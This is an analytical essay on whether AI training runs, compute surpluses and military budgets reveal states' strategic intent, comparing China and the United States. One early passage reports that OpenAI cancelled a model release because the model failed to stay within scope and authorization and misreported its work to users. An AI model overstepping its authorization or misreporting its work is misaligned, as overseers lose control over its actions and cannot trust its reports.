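OpenAI has repeatedly shown what a model can do before selling it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that in 2025 the company announced strong results on olympiad mathematics from a model it had no plans to release in the following months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems, and in September the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model behind them. An observer who raised the alarm in August about a model with no revenue path would have been reacting to a product about a month before its launch.

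GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach customers. OpenAI called off its October release in late September because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", in the company's words. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was also unhappy with how the model reported its work to users. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. That was only seven weeks after the cancellation, and OpenAI may have reused some of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra.

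OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra but earned no revenue from it because of a late safety decision, so the lack of revenue reveals nothing about why the company trained it. But a government could give the same explanation for a model it wanted to keep for itself, and outsiders would struggle to check it. A company's own researchers may also still be using a model that customers can't.

### Keeping a model inside to speed up research

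Training without a product can matter strategically even if it is normal, as these cases suggest. A developer whose best model speeds up its research could pull ahead of its rivals, and its lead would grow if each model helped to build the next. A government seeking power over other states might value that lead more than any weapon today's models could help it design. It would benefit even if private investors had paid for the run, provided it could get access to the results.

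The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, while humans still set its direction. Anthropic considers itself on that path.

Anthropic's own measurements are more modest. It says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic built the index, which it calls a prototype, from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. It also says Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

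The 26 percent figure is a share of work, so it doesn't show how much faster research has become. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would finish in 74 percent of the time, a speedup of about 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be smaller, since people must still supervise the work, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. It could also be larger if Claude helps with the other tasks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which could help them check such figures.

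OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Agents did better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at launching them (35 percent). The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, none of which would appear as revenue.

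Using a model internally has a commercial value that outsiders can't see in the company's accounts. If a company spends $5 billion a year on research computing and a new model makes that research 10 percent more productive, the gain is worth about $500 million a year. A company that cared only about profit could therefore keep the model for internal use, just as a government seeking military power might.

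Revenue doesn't rule out strategic use either, so anyone looking only for models without customers would miss GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which calls Astra the first model the company has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that threshold as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

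How a company divides its compute is a weak warning sign, because a high research share may just mean that the company is young and has few customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that the leading developer would shift compute from serving customers to automated research, with about 35 percent going to experiments and 20 percent to synthetic data. But research and development already took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's own compute spending in 2024, when its business serving customers was much smaller. That share excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

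### Whether an outsider could see the run

Epoch AI's work on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how little outsiders can learn about a training run even when they know which model it produced. Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, which it assessed partly from satellite images. It thought training probably ran from May to September 2024, but allowed for anything from 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the lowest figures imply a cost of about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion.

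Without the later announcement of GPT-4.5, an analyst could not have told from the images whether the site had trained one large model, run thousands of experiments or served customers.

Electricity use might reveal more. In a large run, thousands of chips compute at once and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw can rise and fall sharply within seconds. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings in 2025 because they can damage grid equipment. A utility with fast meters could probably notice them, but a satellite passing overhead occasionally could not. The engineers also proposed smoothing the swings with batteries, software and changes to the chips, which would hide much of the evidence even if the operator only meant to protect the grid.

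Newer training methods make it even harder to distinguish training from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Denain and Wu assume that chips run less efficiently during this training because so much of the work resembles serving. From outside, a cluster training a model this way might look like one answering customers' questions.

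Most of what outsiders know about training comes from the developers. Journalists saw OpenAI's investor documents, MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their costs in order to sell shares, and OpenAI announced its mathematics results. A secret government program would have no share prospectus and no reason to publish its successes. The publicly known runs with no revenue path are therefore more likely to be innocent than those that stay secret.

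## Would a state with strategic aims need to build beyond demand?

A secret military program may create no excess capacity, because it could use data centers that commercial demand already justifies. An observer who watches only for excess capacity would miss a state that has strategic intent but never builds beyond demand.

### Changing the work instead of the building

Uranium fuel for a power reactor cannot be used in a bomb unless its owner enriches it further, in machines that inspectors know how to monitor. In January 2023, for example, IAEA inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between centrifuges at Fordow without telling them. Swabs from the plant then turned out to contain particles enriched to 83.7 percent.

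A data center can switch from commercial to military work without any comparable step. The operator stops one set of jobs, loads different software and data, and starts again on the same chips. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a deal for the full computing power of Colossus 1, xAI's site in Memphis, according to Reuters' *Musk's SpaceX in talks to supply the Pentagon with computing power*. The contract gave Anthropic 300 megawatts of capacity. Satellite images from before and after such a deal could show the same halls, substations and cooling equipment.

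New construction gives much more warning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes sites of more than a gigawatt as typically multi-year projects and puts the lead time for Meta's Hyperion cluster at four to five years.

A reader commenting on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI has a "hard part" that creates a choke point, as enrichment does for nuclear weapons. If the hard part is the training cluster, the comparison works for a state that has no clusters yet. Where companies have already built clusters, the government can skip construction, the stage that outsiders could monitor most easily.

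### A tenth of China's chips for 104 days

China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to National Data Administration figures reported in Global Times. This equals the 1,590 EFLOPS given earlier, or a theoretical 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second.

Suppose the government used a tenth of that stock to train one model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 24 times the computing used for GPT-4, and slightly more than the estimate that Berg and Ho gave in July 2025 for Grok 3, then the largest known run. If the chips achieve 35 percent of their theoretical speed, the time needed is:

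5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.59 × 10²¹ × 0.1 × 0.35) ≈ 9 million seconds, or about 104 days

The other nine tenths of the stock would remain available to customers. The loss might be hard to notice, because about every six weeks in the first nine months of 2026, China added as much capacity as this run would temporarily use.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Capacity and assumptions | Days needed |
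|---|---|
| A tenth of the end-2025 stock, at 35 percent efficiency | 104 |
| The same chips at 20 percent efficiency | 182 |
| The same chips, if the official total counts 8-bit operations and training needs 16-bit | 208 |
| A tenth of the larger stock of September 2026 | 64 |
| All the capacity that the state's platform could schedule at the end of 2025 | 150 |

The 8-bit row matters because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and the Global Times article doesn't specify which precision the official total uses. The stock also includes many weak or outdated chips. A government could take the best tenth of the stock instead of an average tenth, but most of the best chips belong to companies that have none to spare.

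China's AI chips are also spread across many sites. The official report counts 42 large AI clusters. Even if those clusters held all of the country's capacity, the run would need about four of average size to reach a tenth of the stock, equivalent to roughly 159,000 Nvidia H100s. The clusters would have to exchange results over long distances, and sites built to serve customers may lack the fast links that training requires.

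The state's platform could schedule 7 percent of the stock, or 110,000 PFLOPS, meaning that it could assign jobs to that capacity. The chips are not necessarily state-owned, idle or able to all work on one model. An even split across the 1,129 facilities that the platform monitors would give each about 97 PFLOPS, or roughly a hundred H100s, but the real distribution is probably much less even. Beijing could also use more than the 7 percent, since it could give orders directly to a state-owned operator.

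The calculation also leaves out the research behind a model. Final training runs accounted for about 10 to 23 percent of research computing spending at the three developers discussed earlier. At those proportions, the whole project would occupy the same chips for 15 months to three years.

A state could avoid most of that work by fine-tuning a commercial model. If fine-tuning took 1 percent as much computing as the original training run, the same chips could finish it in about a day.

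### How a state gets commercial capacity

The simplest way for a state to get computing capacity is to sign a contract. In July 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that SpaceX was in talks to sell the Pentagon access to data center capacity worth billions of dollars. Reuters could not verify the report, and the *Journal* said the talks could still fail. Amazon had already said in late 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers.

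SpaceX already rents chips to AI companies, and the Pentagon would be another customer. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX's Next Billion-Dollar AI Customer Could Be the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic leases about 325,000 of SpaceX's chips for $1.25 billion a month, and Google about 110,000 for $920 million. These figures imply about $5.30 per chip-hour for Anthropic and $11.50 for Google, perhaps because they rent different chips. At those prices, renting 159,000 chips for 104 days would cost between $2.1 billion and $4.5 billion, which a rich state could pay without building anything.

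A military contract would also make a surplus harder to find. The operator would record the Pentagon's payments as revenue, so an observer comparing revenue with investment would see a smaller surplus. To measure civilian demand, the observer would have to subtract payments from military and intelligence customers, whose contracts may be secret.

The US Army is trying a different arrangement, in which it provides land and receives computing as rent. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Army chose companies to build data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. An Army spokesperson said that the developers would pay the full cost under 50-year leases and could sell excess capacity commercially. The Army and the developers were still negotiating the leases at the time.

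The investment firm Carlyle would build the Fort Bliss site, a three-gigawatt complex due to start operating in 2027. The Army has planned it partly for drone swarms and battle simulations, but an observer who found it full of paying customers might conclude that it had no strategic purpose. An observer might also infer a strategic purpose from its location on an Army base, even if it did mostly commercial work. The Army has not announced how it will divide the computing.

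In an emergency, a government can also issue priority orders like those the Defense Production Act allows. Berg and Ho suggest that the US government could use the act to get power equipment sooner for a national AI project, and note that it invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. They also think the government could requisition electricity from nearby plants, but Congress let the act's general requisition powers lapse in 1953. Priority orders leave few signs in advance because the state doesn't have to pay for capacity before it needs it.

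Owning the operator gives a state influence before any emergency. China already has this influence through its three national telecom companies. In the United States, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requests $1 billion for a fund that would invest in strategic industries, including AI hardware. The fund would be small compared with the AI industry, and a minority stake would not let the Pentagon choose what a data center runs.

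### Military computing in a public budget

The United States has also openly requested money for military computing. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) include a request for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal". The money would pay for hardened data centers approved for highly classified work, and for the first chips and supercomputers to go in them. The procurement account that contains the request received only $474 million for all purposes in fiscal 2025.

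The AI Arsenal is the largest part of a $46 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". Another $16.5 billion would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, and about three quarters of that is for operations rather than equipment. The Department of War wants regional centers in the United States and abroad, small computing units that troops can move, and some capacity that contractors would own and operate. It says the investment will build "enduring strategic advantage".

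The department also gives a more ordinary reason, that buying separate clusters for different offices wastes money. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official said the infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government, so some of it may do civilian work.

Congress had not approved the $46 billion by mid-October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that the administration was still seeking it then. All of it is part of a $350 billion request that the administration wants to pass through budget reconciliation, which avoids the Senate filibuster. The regular budget has a line for AI Arsenal strategy development, but with no money in it. The request is therefore good evidence of the Pentagon's aims but not of its current resources.

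Even this program would be small compared with commercial investment. The full $46 billion is about 6 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026. If 60 percent of the AI Arsenal money went on chips at the H100 price that Berg and Ho assume, it would buy about 390,000 chips, only a fifth more than Anthropic reportedly leases from SpaceX.

When a government states a military purpose in its budget, an observer can read it there instead of inferring it from a surplus. Budgets are less useful for China, which publishes its total defense spending but few details. A publicly disclosed purchase also doesn't show that a state wants to coerce its rivals, since every large army buys computers.

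### What the lack of a surplus proves

If states can rent or redirect commercial computing, finding no surplus is weak evidence against strategic intent. In the earlier example for normal times, where 80 percent of states with strategic intent overbuilt, an observer who found no surplus could lower the probability of intent from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

Suppose instead that only 10 percent of states with strategic intent overbuild, because the rest use capacity that companies have already built. Finding no surplus would then lower the probability only to 9.5 percent.

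This problem is worst for the countries that observers worry about most. A state with almost no AI industry would have to build a large cluster or rent one abroad, and either could attract attention. The United States and China already have many clusters, and much of their capacity is outside the leading AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, although the leading laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

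AI 2027 forecast this kind of redirection in 2025. It predicted that China would keep about 12 percent of the world's AI compute but move it toward a single national effort. Comparing capacity with demand might not reveal such a change, because China's share would stay about the same. However, the competition among Chinese provinces and companies in 2026 does not look much like a single national effort.

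### Why a state might still build its own

A government might not trust a commercial site with its most valuable work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and gives this as a reason for deeper government involvement. Outsiders can't easily check a claim this broad, but a government that believed it would want its own staff, buildings and networks.

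A commercial site can also be better for secrecy. A separate facility may keep spies away from the research, but Brookings calls data centers "costly to conceal", and a huge site with no known customers would attract attention. A state that mainly wants to hide a program's existence might do better to rent part of a busy campus, though it would then have to trust the campus's owner and employees.

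Military users also worry that a supplier could cut them off. After a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over terms of use, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he was alarmed that AI software might fail or refuse a request during a war (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). Owning the data center would solve only part of this problem, because the model might still come from a company and refuse requests. But the government could at least keep running a copy it already had.

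Physical danger is another reason for a dedicated site. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, and Iran's state media said the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Brookings lists reinforced or underground construction and air defenses as possible protection, but warns that they are expensive and may not stop a sustained drone attack. The AI Arsenal's hardened buildings are consistent with a concern about such attacks, but commercial owners in the region now have a reason to harden their sites too.

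The scale of an AI project could also force a state to build. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 how large an American "Manhattan Project" for AI could become if the government pooled private computing resources and spent at the level of earlier national projects. They put the peak annual cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion today. For NASA at the height of Apollo, they use 0.8 percent, or $244 billion, well below the 2.2 percent cited earlier from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

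Their project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, 400 times as many as the run in the Chinese example. It would use computing power equal to about 27 million H100s. Running that hardware in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average electricity use. Berg and Ho think new gas plants could supply the power, but they warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. They also note that researchers would need time for smaller experiments before such a large run.

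The estimate supports a dedicated build less strongly than its size suggests. Berg and Ho reached 27 million by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, so the project would mostly take over chips that companies were expected to buy anyway. They calculate that even without extra power supply, combining the country's compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. The four big technology companies now expect to spend about three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho based on the Apollo program.

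The government would still struggle to hide a project of that size. Cloud customers would lose access or face much higher prices, and AI companies would have to delay their own models. An observer might see a sudden shortage of computing rather than the idle capacity the surplus test predicted.

China could not reach that scale by redirecting its existing computing capacity. At 35 percent efficiency, all the capacity it had at the end of 2025 would need more than 11 years to perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations. To finish in 100 days, China would need nearly seven times its industry ministry's 2030 target. It would need about half that much if the official figures count 16-bit operations and the run uses 8-bit ones. Building that much capacity could well leave a visible surplus. But nobody knows whether a state seeking military power needs a model that large, and better intelligence analysis or drone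 software would probably take far less computing.

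## What have analysts concluded about China and the United States?

Analysts of China have looked for very large clusters, usually to find out whether the country is racing to develop AGI. That is a different question from whether China has strategic intent, because a company can pursue AGI for profit, and an army can want better drone software without caring about AGI.

### A staged debate about China

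In April 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it.

The Skeptic's evidence is mostly about funding and chips. Beijing's much-publicized "AI megaproject" had only $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, but it listed AGI alongside the metaverse, and the projects it described needed data centers with just 1,024 chips. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 alone. American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips, but nobody in China was.

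The Believer counters that American export controls explain the same facts, since Chinese companies would build the clusters if they could get the chips.

The Believer's answer exposes a flaw in the Skeptic's argument, because a state may spend little for lack of means rather than lack of will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is racing, and that 95 percent of states that are not racing spend little. If only 20 percent of racing states would spend little without constraints, low spending lowers the estimate to about 8 percent. If controls and scarce capital would keep spending low in 80 percent of racing states, the estimate falls only to about 27 percent.

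The Believer's argument is flawed too, because the Believer could blame export controls whenever China fails to build a cluster. A Believer who always does this will never count low spending as evidence against a race, and so needs other evidence that China wants AGI.

The Skeptic's best reply is that China spread its new AI chips across many small sites, and a lot of them were underused. By one estimate, the country added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. How China used these chips is better evidence than the size of the budgets, since export controls limit how many chips it can get but don't make anyone scatter them.

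Even so, the scattering is weaker evidence of Beijing's wishes than the Skeptic suggests. The chips belonged to many companies and local governments, and local officials had their own reasons to build. The chips may have stayed scattered because Beijing didn't want a giant cluster, or because it couldn't make the owners give them up.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It also criticized the question for treating China as a single actor. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted AGI, most officials wanted practical applications, and investors were undecided. ChinaTalk warned that its conclusion could soon be outdated, and that it could change if the government or big investors moved to centralize resources.

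### Later readings of Chinese policy

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) is close to the Believer's position. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow testifying to a House committee, is closer to the Skeptic's. Two other analyses fall between them: *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy.

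| Analysis | What China is doing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamestown Foundation | Pursuing AGI as a top priority, with frontier research and wide adoption as "inseparable pillars" | Official plans, Politburo sessions, research institutes |
| Chan | Using AI to improve many industries; policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" | National programs, companies' products, limits on chips and capital |
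| CSIS | Likely to gather enough compute for at least one laboratory to match the Americans | Chip counts, reorganized ministries, reasoning about what a Chinese planner would do |
| Rhodium Group | Competing on deployment, but it "has not abandoned the frontier race" | Market shares, adoption targets, company statements |

Jamestown hardly uses spending as evidence. It traces the wording of official documents from the 2017 national AI plan to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, and lists the institutions set up alongside them. The most persuasive example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. The commercial boom can't explain the institute, because it opened more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

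The wording of official statements is weaker evidence, because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for developing 通用人工智能, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that a *People's Daily* article soon afterwards used the term for systems that can do several kinds of task. Jamestown accepts that Xi Jinping did not use the term in an important 2018 speech but argues that his call for frontier breakthroughs presupposed an ambition to build AGI.

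Chan and Jamestown both rely on the AI+ plan but read it in opposite ways. Chan argues that a program to put AI into factories, hospitals and schools shows that adoption is the goal. Jamestown argues that adoption also helps frontier research by bringing in money and political support. If Jamestown is right, a large budget for factory robots would not be evidence against a drive for AGI. Spending data therefore can't settle the disagreement unless they show how much goes to frontier research.

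Chan also cites the efficiency of Chinese models, many of which do well with few chips. But Chinese developers have little choice, as he acknowledges, and a country racing with too few chips would also work on efficiency. Decisions that made the shortage worse are more informative. *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) mentions one such decision, Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get, even if this hurt its own chipmakers somewhat.

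Chan describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent. If China lacks chips, a government that wanted AGI would start by making them, but so would one that feared sanctions or wanted a bigger electronics industry. ChinaTalk's Skeptic makes the same point about a $47 billion state fund for chipmaking.

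Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and offense. An analyst could therefore agree with him about AGI and still think that China wants military power from AI.

CSIS argued that national totals of AI chips are the wrong measure because China only has to concentrate enough of them in one place. It forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but thought China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 and might later keep up with American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000.

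This is a sensible way to judge whether China could train a frontier model. The claims about intent are more speculative, because CSIS works out what a smart Chinese planner would do and expects Beijing to do the same. For example, it suggests that China might hide a large cluster at an aluminum smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, where heavy power use would look normal, but it does not identify any such site. It also suggests that Americans might learn of a breakthrough one to two years late. Analysts who expect concealment will also find it hard to count the absence of a visible cluster as evidence that none exists.

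CSIS suggests that China may have set a modest official target, 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, to avoid provoking Washington. China has since announced AI capacity more than five times as large. The two figures may count different kinds of operation, but China's decision to publish the larger one makes CSIS's suggestion less plausible.

### Speeches, committees and licenses

Analysts on both sides rely heavily on what officials say and how they organize the government, and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same person or event. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which China set up in 2023. CSIS sees the commission and Ding's control of chip policy as signs that Beijing is concentrating authority. ChinaTalk's Skeptic quotes Ding's promise that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

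Ding's promise was easy to make, so it is weak evidence of intent. The new commission is harder to dismiss because reorganizing ministries takes effort. But its work covers science and technology in general, so it is weak evidence of a race to AGI in particular.

The Believer also cites DeepSeek's access to China's top leaders. Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company's success in early 2025. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Seating can indicate which industries the party wants to honor, but it is weak evidence of where the money will go.

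Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for regulators to let the public use it. By accepting a delay that hurt a leading company, the government showed it cared about political control as well as speed. This gives the Skeptic's argument about licensing some support, but Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyzes security threats, points out that the rules hold back only developers who want to offer products to the public. A laboratory building a model for its own use or for the state would not have to wait.

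### What Chinese companies spend now

The Skeptic's spending figures soon became outdated. SemiAnalysis puts the combined capital expenditure of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at about $35 billion in 2024 and more than $50 billion in 2025. It expects about $100 billion in 2026, United Daily News reports.

Plans have changed quickly at ByteDance, which created TikTok. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company planned to spend $23 billion in 2026. ByteDance raised that plan by at least 25 percent in May 2026, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* gives the new total as more than 200 billion yuan and attributes the increase partly to rising memory prices, so not all of the increase buys more computing. Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs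 Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing a budget more than twice that size.

The forecast of $100 billion for the four companies seems to assume that ByteDance will spend closer to $30 billion. Alibaba spent $19 billion and Tencent $12 billion in 2025, according to Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*. In the second quarter of 2026, their combined spending was running at about $70 billion a year. If they kept that up and ByteDance spent $70 billion, the three companies' total would be about $140 billion. Blackwood's *Data center build-out in China* gives a much lower figure for the four companies, $84 billion by 2027.

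On SemiAnalysis's figures, Chinese and American spending have both nearly tripled in two years. The four big American technology companies spent about seven times as much as the four Chinese companies in 2024 and expect to do so again in 2026. The Skeptic could still say that China is far behind, but no longer that Chinese companies are unwilling to spend heavily on AI.

Two of the Skeptic's other claims are out of date. A cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips now operates in Zhengzhou, although the largest American clusters have also grown. DeepSeek was worth about $52 billion after its 2026 fundraising, compared with the estimate of $10 billion at most in ChinaTalk's debate.

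The new spending doesn't prove the Believer right either, because much of it has an obvious commercial purpose. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users. ByteDance made a profit of about $50 billion in 2025 and expects to pay for much of its investment out of that. Some executives do want AGI, but Alibaba's Eddie Wu describes it in business terms, telling investors that about half of the world's GDP is wages, so AGI could create the world's largest industry.

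The location of the computing also suggests that companies are making many of the decisions. According to Bianews' *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), SemiAnalysis estimates that large Chinese companies lease about 4 gigawatts of data center capacity abroad and expects this to double between 2026 and 2029. Beijing could not count on that capacity in a conflict, since the host governments could shut it off. Bianews also reports that ByteDance is discussing another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which would roughly double its capacity in China. That would be the kind of concentration CSIS expects, but it would come from a private company with plenty of customers to serve.

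A dollar also buys less computing in China than in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares a Huawei system that costs about $8 million with an Nvidia system that costs about $2.6 million. The Huawei system does nearly twice as many operations per second, so Nvidia's provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. An analyst estimating China's capabilities should therefore count computing power. Spending is a better guide to determination, because it shows how much a company is prepared to pay for its goal, even when it gets less for its money.

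Outsiders are also unsure how much data center capacity China has. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. With so wide a range, analysts who agree on how to interpret a surplus could still disagree about whether China has one.

### The same test applied to the United States

ChinaTalk's Skeptic looked for large budgets, giant clusters, investors willing to bet on AGI, and officials who talk about a race. The United States had all of these in 2025 and has more of them now.

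| Sign | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four large technology companies, 2026 | About $100 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP | $720–740 billion, or more than 2 percent of GDP |
| Data center capacity (Everlyn and colleagues) | More than 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts |
| Largest clusters | At least 100,000 chips | Hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Official language | Xi told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI | A 2025 executive order seeks "global AI dominance" |
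| Government funding | Probably more | Probably less |
| Idle capacity | Common in local centers | Rare; customers compete for space |

An observer judging by the amount of investment and official language would suspect the United States first. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, has warned of an "AI arms race", and the Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for its own AI infrastructure. CSIS says American export controls and industrial policy together aim to push China back as far as possible and propel the United States toward AGI. Rhodium Group describes, and criticizes, a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its lead and gain lasting technological and geopolitical dominance.

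The last two rows of the table point to China. Recorded Future judged in 2025 that Chinese governments probably spend more on AI than American ones do, while private investment in American AI companies is far larger. The test therefore points to China if an analyst counts only government money and to the United States if the analyst counts all of it, so American and Chinese analysts can each end up suspecting the other country.

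Americans can reasonably reply that Amazon and Microsoft are private companies that want profits. ByteDance is too, so a fair test has to treat its spending the same way. There may be good reasons to think that Beijing has more control over ByteDance than Washington has over Amazon, but they come from knowledge of the two political systems, not from the size of the investments.

If the American boom is mostly commercial, the case against China is also weaker. The largest AI investment in the world would be a false alarm. An American who accepts that has to assume false alarms are more common, which makes similar investment in China weaker evidence of strategic intent.

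### How Chinese military researchers read American AI

Chinese military researchers have drawn conclusions about American power from a company's work. Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025) to see how researchers reacted to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining cases the event did not affect. After AlphaGo, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published significantly more on military AI than the method estimated it would have otherwise.

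DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by an American company, and it had built AlphaGo to play a board game. These researchers nevertheless treated its success as an extension of American state power.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines a smaller set of writing in more detail, covering 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety of them mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Interest grew quickly from 2015, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for using new technology to keep its military lead. AlphaGo and two White House reports on AI followed in 2016, and China published its own national AI plan in 2017.

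The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo and its military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a country that falls behind in military AI may never catch up, because it may not have time in a war. Hu later co-wrote a full-page article on AGI and warfare that *PLA Daily* published in January 2025, according to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026). Some people in the Chinese military are clearly thinking about AGI, but one article doesn't show that their views are official policy.

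These studies probably overstate how alarmed Chinese officials are. Most people who write about military AI think it is important, and the 140 articles do not represent the PLA's official position. A few authors are skeptical, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warn that adopting AI with only a vague understanding of it could harm the military's modernization.

The researchers were also reacting to American AI capabilities and to announcements by American officials, not to spending. Neither study establishes how Chinese analysts interpret today's data center boom. But if they could see a board game as evidence of American military power, they could probably see $700 billion of data centers in one year the same way.

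### What a wrong reading costs

The most likely harm is a worse security dilemma, which may already be under way. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* finds that both countries have already invested more in military AI because they fear each other, and warns that the rivalry could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Private companies can add to this fear. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI has described China as determined to overtake the United States by 2030, a claim that also supports the case for helping American AI companies build faster.

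Export controls show how a response to suspicion can create new evidence for it. Washington restricted chip sales because it feared what China would do with advanced AI. Chan says that the restrictions led Chinese leaders to prioritize making their own chips. American analysts may now take China's huge state-backed chip program as proof that the fear was right, even though China might have built much less of it without the restrictions.

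Xiao suggests why this cycle is hard to stop. A game-theoretic model elsewhere in the dissertation predicts that states often impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, rather than when it is greatest. A country that tries to become independent of foreign suppliers can therefore provoke the sanctions it feared. Xiao uses the model to explain why Washington restricted chip sales as China approached technological independence.

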